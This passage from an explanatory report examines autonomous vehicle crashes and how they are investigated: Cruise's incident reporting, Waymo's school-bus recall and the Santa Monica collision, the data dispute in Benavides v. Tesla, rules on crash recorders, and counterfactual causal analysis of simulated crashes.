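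The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the company's cars might not respond safely to pedestrians and that it had not disclosed the second movement. Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later. Vogt and other senior staff left, and in December the company cut its workforce by 24%. It offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle a charge of withholding information and eventually paid $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 over the incomplete crash reports.

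The criminal case ended that November, when Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deal that deferred prosecution. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work the following month.

That admission is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The law firm had evidence for its view, since Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials the same day. But the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but not the officials who said that Cruise had misled them.

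### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Much of what Cruise said in the first days was true. The Nissan did hit the woman first, and its driver did flee. But the company misled people by explaining the collision and leaving out what its car did next. A clip that ends at the impact shows why the Cruise car hit her, but gives viewers no sign that it made a further manoeuvre that also needs explaining.

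The same pressure shows in how the claim about avoidability changed between Exponent's analysis and Cruise's public statement. Exponent calculated the latest moment at which braking would have prevented contact, but concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable". When Cruise announced the findings on its website in January 2024, it wrote that the car had "unavoidably struck her". Each version is more favourable to Cruise than the one before, and a reader who saw only the last would not know that Exponent had calculated when the car needed to brake.

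Exponent's analysis still has value. It reported that the map was mislabelled, that the car's software got the pedestrian's location wrong, and that the car behaved worse after the impact than an attentive human would have. Cruise gained nothing from those findings, which is a good reason to believe them. The conclusions that helped the company need more checking, which is hard for outsiders to do. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible, but he had no logs and could base his criticism only on what Cruise chose to publish. Much of the detail on how the software interpreted the scene around the impact is blacked out.

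The position of the woman's body at impact is in doubt. Koopman states that she was at least partly on the Cruise car's bonnet before it ran over her, citing interview notes in which a remote operator recalled seeing her "flung onto hood of AV". He does not address Exponent's account, in which she had landed face down on the road before the car reached her. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview the operator. Anyone with the complete video and sensor logs could probably settle the question quickly, so it matters what the law requires a company to keep and hand over, an issue in Benavides v. Tesla.

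## Waymo in 2026: school buses, a struck child and a repair that may not have held

In San Francisco, the Cruise car might have done less harm if it had waited for its remote staff before moving again. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody inside illegally passed a school bus after waiting for remote staff, who gave it a wrong answer.

The bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, which hold stop signs out from the driver's side, were extended. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a bus showing those signals. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. The following account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary facts that may change.

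Three vehicles drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, whose staff answer such questions from a distance but don't drive the car. Another vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

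### A human answer inside the decision

The agent's "No" is the obvious cause, since a "Yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was. But the outcome also depended on the prompt, which asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that the agent saw some other kind of vehicle or a school bus with its lights off. Separate questions would have made a mistake easier to spot. The NTSB has not yet reported what the agent could see or how long the agent looked.

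The software then had to accept the agent's answer before the car could proceed. It had already stopped the car, so it must have given some weight to the possibility that a bus was loading, and the stop arms stayed out after the reply. A stricter rule could have held the car until its own sensors agreed with the agent, or until a second agent confirmed the answer. Such a rule would sometimes delay traffic unnecessarily, but that seems a minor problem compared with sending a car past children. The preliminary facts don't cover how the software weighed the reply against what its cameras detected.

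Shepardson (2026), in the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, wrote that the passing vehicles prompted the car to send its question. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that the vehicles prompted the question. If Shepardson is right, the software was treating other drivers' lawbreaking as evidence about the bus.

In Tempe, investigators could follow each label through Uber's logs. A log of the Austin event can include the agent's answer and when it arrived, but not the reason for it. Investigators can interview the agent, although people's later accounts of quick decisions aren't always accurate. Engineers could replay the log with "Yes" in place of "No" to confirm that the car would have stayed. To find out whether the prompt's wording misled the agent, they would have to show other agents the same images with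 differently worded prompts.

In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. because of earlier violations. Shepardson reports that Waymo refused. The January event happened during those hours.

### The 2025 recall

Waymo's problem with school buses became public after one of its cars in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus on 22 September 2025, then drove around the front of it, past its stop arm and close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which officials judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo decided on a repair the same month. The Austin school district later reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one of them, a student was still crossing the road, according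 to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025).

Waymo gave its explanation in a filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The repair made staying put take precedence while a bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and then formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had it.

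This explanation is useful because it names an old feature, a new change and the date on which the two combined, so it can be checked against later events. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether the violations were new or Waymo had failed to notice them for years. According to Waymo's account, they were new, which Koopman points out weakens any safety claim based on miles driven with earlier software.

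The violations continued after 17 November, when they should have stopped if Waymo had found the whole cause. The Austin district told CBS News that it had issued a 20th citation after Waymo called the problem fixed (*Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, 2025). By mid-January the district's count was 24 (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

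On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator acted because most of the incidents it had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. The query could lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) stresses that it is not a finding that the repair failed. The total number of incidents is confidential.

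### Why recurrence tests an explanation

When engineers remove a suspected cause and the failure stops, their explanation gains support. If the failure returns, they may have only partly removed the cause, a second cause may have existed all along, or newer software may have added one. The failure count can also change for reasons unrelated to how the cars drive.

Some of the Austin incidents are weak evidence that the repair failed. School Transportation News reported that the district's lawyer complained of five violations after a letter from Waymo dated 5 November. But Waymo did not finish installing the new software until 17 November, so the cars involved may still have been running the old version. The last of the 12 citations that Waymo traced to the fault was on 14 November, which is consistent with that explanation. Koopman writes that Waymo seems to have had two failed fixes, but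 the evidence for a failure after 17 November is much stronger than the evidence for one before it.

The fact that most incidents came after the repair is weaker evidence that it failed than it may seem, because the period after the repair was longer. Waymo's faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Suppose that all the later incidents in NHTSA's count happened in the 19 weeks from then to the end of March. At an unchanged weekly rate, 19 out of every 28 incidents, or 68%, would come after the repair. NHTSA's public statement is consistent with both a bare majority, which would mean that the rate had roughly halved, and a share near 70%, which would mean that the repair had achieved almost nothing.

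Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because the district's buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to see a violation. The cameras explain why Austin has more reported cases than other cities, but they are a poor explanation for the cases after the repair, because the district was already reporting violations before it.

The event on East Oltorf Street suggests a second cause. Waymo's recall explanation describes a car that is yielding to a school bus when its software calculates that the car is in the way. In January the software could not tell whether the car was facing a school bus with active signals. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo mentions working with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that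 its engineers were also trying to improve how the cars recognise the signals. The November repair could have worked as designed and still let the car go, because a rule to stay stopped for active signals has no effect once the software has accepted that there are none.

The figures in the recall report also allow for other causes. Waymo traced 12 citations to the fault, but by early December the Austin district had counted 20 violations and Atlanta's public schools had counted six. Not every violation leads to a citation, so the difference doesn't prove there was another cause. But nobody outside Waymo can tell from these figures whether the fault it described caused all the violations.

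Engineers could use Waymo's logs to check, for each incident after 17 November, whether the software had calculated that the car was blocking a priority vehicle. If the car drove on because of that calculation, the repair failed. If the software had made no such calculation, the repair may have held, but the explanation covered only some of the violations. Re-running the incidents in simulation, with one element changed at a time, would help to separate the causes. Researchers at King's College London have tried this approach on simulated crashes. NHTSA also aims to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

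Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, some later change may have worked, though the statement doesn't identify it. The company had also sounded confident in December, when its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had brought the cars to "a level better than human drivers" around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers do break this rule, and five other vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But comparing the rates requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus, and neither Peña's statement nor Koopman's article gives that information.

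### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

Eleven days after the Austin event, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. This time Waymo published a specific comparison with a human driver.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is also preliminary and draws on video from the school and the Waymo car. At about 8:30 a.m. the car dropped off a passenger outside the school, turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. The car stopped almost at once and, unlike the Cruise car in San Francisco, did not move again until a remote agent gave it directions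 to the kerb.

Five days after the crash, NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later wrote that the SUV was in a queue at a stop sign and that a child was getting out of the vehicle behind it. A line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is a stronger warning that a child might step out than a single double-parked vehicle.

The impact speed comes from Waymo, as the NTSB has not published one. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6. The company's mandatory crash report, a copy of which Platform Aeronaut published as *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), lists 6 mph. Waymo also says that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

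### How Waymo models an attentive driver

That figure comes from a model called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), describe a driver who is always attentive and "does not exist in the human population". This driver is harder to beat than the average motorist, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

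One part of the model sets the driver's response time, which depends on how the situation develops rather than being fixed. Researchers can fit this part to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road. A second part sets how the driver brakes and steers. A simulation then puts the modeled driver in the car's place and reruns the conflict.

Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, tried this on 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and the modelled human prevented 10. The system also left less risk of serious injury in every case. The sample is small and Waymo was assessing its own product, but the method compares every version of the software with the same modelled human.

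Waymo's claim about the Santa Monica crash depends on how much faster its car reacted than a human driver would have. It is easy to believe that a computer reacted faster, but fractions of a second change the result. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, a human who hits the girl at 14 mph must have started braking only about a quarter of a second after the Waymo car did. A human who was a tenth of a second behind the car would hit her at about 10 mph, and one who was four-tenths behind would hit her before starting to slow. These are estimates from the published speeds. Waymo's post gives neither the response time nor the braking rate that the model used, so outsiders can't check the 14 mph figure.

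### What the comparison leaves out

The modelled human starts with the car's own speed and position, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge. They separate conflict avoidance, such as slowing down where parked cars block the view, from collision avoidance, the emergency braking or steering once a conflict has begun. NIEON tests only collision avoidance.

In this crash the speed beforehand may have decided the outcome. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph uses up 17² − 6² = 253 in units of speed squared. A car that began the same braking at the same point would therefore have stopped short of the girl if it had been travelling at less than

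√253 ≈ 15.9 mph.

The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal, but the site was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. On these figures, a car approaching at 15 mph would not have touched her, though the margin is narrow and depends on Waymo's rounded speeds. A comparison that fixes the approach at 17 mph therefore leaves out a slower approach, one of the main things that might have gone differently.

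NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency will investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day and the children nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. Santa Monica police said the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from a nearby crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That helps to explain how she came to be in the road, but not why the car passed the queue at 17 mph.

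Waymo has since built a model, Reference Driver, that could address part of this question. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that Waymo produced the 14 mph figure with an older model. Waymo (2026) says Reference Driver can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) explain how the model works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver keeps a set of possible futures for the other vehicle and at first gives more weight to those in which that vehicle obeys the rules of the road. As events depart from what the driver expects and prefers, a measure of surprise builds up. When it passes a threshold, the driver drops the current plan and picks a new one that balances avoiding a collision against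 staying in its lane, holding its speed and keeping a safe margin.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a vehicle braking ahead and an oncoming vehicle crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a third, in which a vehicle fails to give way at a junction. The model reproduced human responses closely, and its success on the third situation is good evidence that it was not merely tuned to the first two. But every situation involved another vehicle, and none had a child running out of a queue. The model needs testing against how people drive past schools before anyone uses it to judge how fast a careful person would do so.

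Even a perfect model of a human driver would show only whether a person would have done better. Suppose two cars both slowed from 17 mph to 6. One car's software might have allowed for hidden pedestrians and calculated that 17 mph was slow enough, while the other's might not have accounted for anyone in the gap until the girl appeared. The comparison would score both the same, although they would need different repairs. The NTSB released its preliminary facts on both the Austin and Santa Monica events on 3 March 2026 and has not yet determined a probable cause for either. To explain the Santa Monica crash, its investigators will need to know what the software predicted for the space between those two vehicles before the girl ran out of it, and whether any rule required the car to slow down outside a school at 8:30 a.m.

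## Benavides v. Tesla and the rules on crash recorders

The NTSB can require Waymo to hand over the logs of what its car predicted outside the school in Santa Monica. People injured in a crash usually have to sue to get such records, often from the company they blame. In Benavides v. Tesla, a federal lawsuit in Florida, the plaintiffs spent well over a year asking for data that Tesla had held since the night of the crash.

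On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

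Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance feature, not an automated driving system. It can steer and control speed, but a human has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The case matters here for what it shows about access to evidence. Like the systems in the earlier crashes, Autopilot detects objects, plans a path, and records both.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. McGee, who admitted he had been distracted, settled separately.

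### The missing snapshot

After a serious crash, a Tesla sends the company a "collision snapshot". Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained the process in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The car's computer gathers the relevant data into one file, compresses it and transmits it. Tesla's servers unpack the file and index the contents under two numbers, one for the Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Staff can then make an augmented video, which overlays the camera footage with what the software was detecting and planning.

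McGee's car did all this within minutes. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that Tesla's server had stored the file by 9:16 p.m. Florida time, two minutes after the crash. The car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking marks a file for deletion but leaves its contents in memory until the computer writes something over them. Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, cites testimony that this was standard practice for Teslas.

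Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked Tesla for the crash data a month later. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what his letter should ask for. The company sent call logs and the owner's manual, but no snapshot. In June Riso took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence against it. Switching the computer on could start a software update that overwrote the unlinked file.

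The plaintiffs requested the crash data in May 2023. Tesla says it searched its servers by both index numbers and found forward-facing video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot. It concluded that the car had never sent one, and told the plaintiffs and the court that it had nothing more to produce.

The plaintiffs got the two computers from the Highway Patrol in August 2024, more than five years after the crash. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years copying data from Autopilot computers. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, he opposed Tesla's proposal to power up the Autopilot computer and see what it held. Instead, the plaintiffs' team made use of a bit-for-bit copy of its memory chip, because such a copy includes unlinked files. Greentheonly searched the copy and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

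Alan Moore, the forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, recovered the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents and used to check whether two copies match. According to Electrek, Tesla produced its own copy in May 2025. But Bloom had written in her order of 14 April that the plaintiffs had already received everything they had requested, which is hard to reconcile with the May date.

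### Negligence or concealment

Tesla admitted having the snapshot all along but said it had made an honest mistake. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy". The plaintiffs said Tesla had steered the police away from the file and later tried to delete it. They asked Bloom either to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or to treat it as proved that Autopilot was defective.

Bloom refused both. She found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs also had the data three months before trial, in time for their experts to use it. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the augmented video.

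Testimony at the trial that July left it unclear why the data was missing from Tesla's central database. One witness from the Autopilot team said that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy there. Law360 reported that David Shoemaker, who manages the team, thought the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident, but could not explain how. Electrek says Tesla lied. Bloom had reviewed the depositions and was not persuaded that Tesla had lied, so her finding of negligence deserves more weight than Electrek's headline, though proving bad faith requires strong evidence.

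The plaintiffs faced the same practical problem whether Tesla hid the data or sincerely believed it had none. They recovered the file because the police had kept the hardware, nothing had overwritten the memory, and someone outside Tesla knew how to read it. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

The dispute is also part of the appeal. In a post-verdict motion, Tesla (2025) argued that its handling of the data was irrelevant to whether the car was defective, and that accusations of a cover-up had inflamed the jury. The first point has some force, since what a maker does with a file afterwards doesn't change the car's design. But the plaintiffs argued that the data handling showed Tesla knew of the defects, and Bloom had let them say so in closing. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing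 that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where several business groups support it in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the plaintiffs had told the court the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. In November, with the appeal still pending, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* Tesla's reply that McGee's recklessness caused the crash. Tesla also argues that even if it is liable, Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes, which would reduce the total to about $170 million.

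### What the recovered data could settle

Both sides said the snapshot supported their case. In the augmented video, the software detects a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the place where the couple stood. Smith told jurors this proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching.

The distances don't prove that. At 62 mph a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds, and people often take longer than that to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The software's detection of a vehicle also doesn't establish when a person could have seen it. Tesla's argument depends on what an attentive driver could have seen earlier, such as the stop sign, the flashing light and the reflectors at the end of the road.

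The plaintiffs also claimed that radar logs showed the car detecting the parked SUV from more than 350 feet away. If so, the car could have stopped by braking at just over 4 metres per second squared, even with a half-second delay. But radar also picks up signs and other roadside objects, so an echo doesn't show that the software had recognised an obstacle in the car's path.

The two sides' accounts of the warnings can both be true. Moore found no "Take Over Immediately" alert in the logs. Tesla says the car gave McGee one audible warning to put his hands on the wheel and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, including one that cruise control would not brake because his foot was on the accelerator. Electrek reports that the logs showed no steering or braking by the driver, which is consistent with his foot being on the accelerator.

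Moore also found that the car's map marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, but Autopilot stayed on. This is directly relevant to the argument that Tesla should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot. An ordinary crash recorder would not have contained the map restriction.

### Three kinds of recorder

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of basic information about a crash. The US rule, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations, doesn't require cars to have one, but it sets the minimum data that a recorder must store if a car has one. That data includes speed, throttle, whether the brakes were on, whether the driver wore a seat belt and when the airbags fired. The rule originally required five seconds of speed and brake data from before the crash, sampled twice a second. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds, sampled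 ten times a second, for future vehicles.

These recorders suit collisions between vehicles better than collisions with pedestrians. Part 563 requires a record when an airbag or similar restraint deploys, or when the car's speed changes by at least 5 mph within 0.15 seconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 70-kilogram person loses about 3% of its speed. The car in the Tempe crash was traveling at 39 mph, so it would have lost about 1.3 mph, and the impact alone would not have met the 5 mph threshold.

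UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers a different kind of car, one that can keep its lane on a motorway without the driver watching but may ask the driver to take over. The recorder it requires logs when the system switches on or off, when and why the system asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. The times are accurate only to within about a second. That is enough to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but too coarse to show the order of events within a period as short as Uber's one second of action suppression.

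Developers' logs can contain far more than the two regulated recorders must store, but the developer decides what to keep and in what format. The table compares the recorders' minimum contents with what a detailed log can hold.

| Question about a crash | Event data recorder (US minimum) | UN Regulation 157 recorder | Developer's own logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going, and were the brakes on? | Yes | No | Yes |
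| Was the driver wearing a seat belt? | Yes | Only if unbuckling led to a takeover request | If kept |
| Was the system or a human driving? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the car ask the driver to take over? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What did the software detect, and how did it label it? | No | No | If the system produces labels and the developer keeps them |
| What movement did it predict, and what did it plan? | No | No | If the system produces them and the developer keeps them |
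| What did a remote agent tell the car? | No | No | If kept |
| Why did a neural network choose a label? | No | No | Not directly; engineers need to run further tests |

In Tempe, the first two recorders together could have shown how fast the car was going and that Uber's system was driving until the operator grabbed the wheel. They would not have shown that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg and discarding her path. In San Francisco, they could not have shown why the Cruise car pulled forward after the impact.

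### Duties to record and hand over

Regulation 157 requires the recorder to survive a severe crash, resist tampering and be readable through a standard interface. It leaves each country to decide by law who may read the data. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations of this kind, so even this limited record is not required there.

A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving systems in general, including those in cars with no driver. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum, which had scheduled a vote for June. UN regulations take effect no sooner than six months after governments are notified of their adoption, so even if the forum adopted this one in June, it would not take effect until around the start of 2027. The draft would require vehicles to record data and manufacturers to monitor their vehicles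 in service and report safety problems.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives more weight to investigation. The government can make recording and sharing data a condition of authorising a self-driving vehicle. It still has to set most of the detail in regulations, and it has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Act also provides for inspectors who can enter premises, examine vehicles and demand information. Under the Act, their job is to find out what went wrong and reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability.

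The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold safety information that the authorities require. The offence is more serious if a death or serious injury follows. This provision is meant to deter conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging from its crash reports. It would be less useful against the failure Bloom found in Florida, where a company searched badly and reported in good faith that it had nothing.

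China requires cars to record more. Its national standard GB 44497-2024, compulsory for new models from January 2026, requires vehicles with automated driving systems to record data on the system's operation, the driver's actions and the car's surroundings. With the data on surroundings, an investigator can begin to compare what was on the road with what the car did, which the Regulation 157 recorder doesn't allow.

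US rules give the public more access to the simplest recorder than to the most informative one. Under a 2015 federal law, the contents of an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. Part 563 also requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. Neither provision covers a file on a company server, such as Tesla's snapshot. An injured person has to request the file in a lawsuit and rely on the company to find it.

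A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and revised in June 2025 requires manufacturers and operators to report specified crashes in which an automated system or Level 2 driver assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. They must report the most serious crashes within five days. NHTSA publishes much of this information, but companies may mark three items as confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. Tesla withheld the narratives for its 2025 robotaxi crashes in Austin, while Waymo generally allowed its own to be published.

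Those three items matter a great deal for explaining a crash. The software version would let outsiders check whether a failure continued after an update, as with Waymo's school bus recall. Without the narrative, a reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist at 10 mph but not which of them was turning.

### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. Detailed logs can show competitors how a planner ranks hazards or how well a sensor performs in rain. Video may identify passengers and bystanders. Engineers may also write less frankly if they expect their early guesses about a crash to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. US law gives such material considerable protection. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media that the government may withhold commercial information that a company customarily keeps private and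 supplies under an assurance of privacy, without proof that publication would cause substantial competitive harm.

These reasons are much stronger for raw logs and source code than for a paragraph describing a crash. A competitor learns little from reading that a robotaxi reversed into a parked car. Waymo's readable narratives suggest that a company can publish such descriptions and stay in business, although one company's choice doesn't prove disclosure is harmless for everyone.

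Courts and investigators can also see material that the public cannot. A judge can order a company to give its logs to the other side's experts and forbid those experts to share what they learn. An independent expert can then test the company's account without giving the data to competitors. But secrecy can also hinder other plaintiffs. Bloom issued her ruling on Tesla's missing data under seal, so other people suing over Autopilot could not immediately learn from it.

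That arrangement works only if the other side can prove that the data exists. In Benavides, the main obstacle was proving that the snapshot had reached the server, not Tesla's trade secrets. The plaintiffs proved it with a file name, an acknowledgement and a checksum, none of which reveals how Autopilot works. A rule could require manufacturers to give those details to the car's owner and the police after every serious crash, and to keep the file until any investigation or lawsuit has ended. Under such a rule, Riso could have asked for the right file by name in May 2019.

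## Finding the cause by re-running the crash: the King's College London experiments

Even if investigators had every record that the plaintiffs in Benavides v. Tesla struggled to get, and could re-run the car's software in a simulator, they would still have to work out which parts of the scene caused the crash. A group at King's College London, with Moshe Vardi of Rice University, wrote two papers in 2026 on doing this automatically. Their programs re-run a simulated crash hundreds of times with different obstacles missing and check whether the same crash happens again.

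### Two rocks and two matches

The simplest test for a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis gave this "but-for" test its modern form in 1973. It works well when one thing made the difference, but fails when something else would have produced the same result.

In Lewis's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so by the but-for test her throw was not a cause. In another standard example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest. Either match alone would have burned it down, so by the same test neither arsonist caused the fire.

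The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed actual causality, a theory of what caused one particular event, to handle such cases. It lets the investigator fix some other facts before applying the but-for test. If the second arsonist's match had never fallen, there would have been no fire without the first, so the first match counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second. For the bottle, the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched it. The bottle then breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause.

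The problem with the arsonists also occurs on the road. A car is waiting to turn left at a junction, and either of two other road users would be enough to make it stop. Removing one of them changes nothing, because the car still waits for the other. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes a method that starts from an empty junction and adds the road users one at a time, which reveals that each of them stops the car.

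### Switching obstacles on and off

The first King's paper, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), applies the theory to a simulated car on a track with obstacles. The researchers used LiteRacer, an open-source simulator in which a neural network receives lidar images and sets the car's steering and acceleration. The network was trained to drive the car to the end of the track without a collision. The researchers searched for obstacle layouts that made the car crash, then tried to explain those crashes without looking inside the network.

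The causal model has a switch for each obstacle, where 1 keeps the obstacle and 0 removes it. The simulator runs the car with the chosen obstacles, and a single output records whether the original crash happened again. The track's shape and width stay fixed because the car needs a track to drive on, and changing the track would make the crash a different event.

The researchers count two crashes as the same type if the car hits the same obstacle. In one of their runs, the car still crashed after they removed an obstacle, but in a different way. If the output recorded only whether the car crashed, it would not change, and the removed obstacle would seem irrelevant, just as Suzy's throw seems irrelevant if all that matters is whether the bottle broke. Comparing exact paths would make almost every obstacle seem relevant, because almost any removal shifts the car slightly.

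Investigators of a real crash would have to make a similar choice about what the output records. In the Tempe crash, an output that recorded only whether the car hit Elaine Herzberg would be the same for an impact at 10 mph as for one at 39 mph, although she would have been much more likely to survive at 10 mph. Investigators trying to explain her death would need an output that includes the impact speed.

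Elimelech and colleagues also include an obstacle in an explanation only if the car's sensors detected it before the crash. An obstacle further along the track can't have influenced a car that never detected it. Such obstacles stay in place during the exhaustive re-runs, though, because a car that gets past the point of the original crash may reach them.

### Enough to cause a crash, or needed for it

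A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the same crash when the others are removed. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. Neither kind of set can contain a smaller one that also qualifies.

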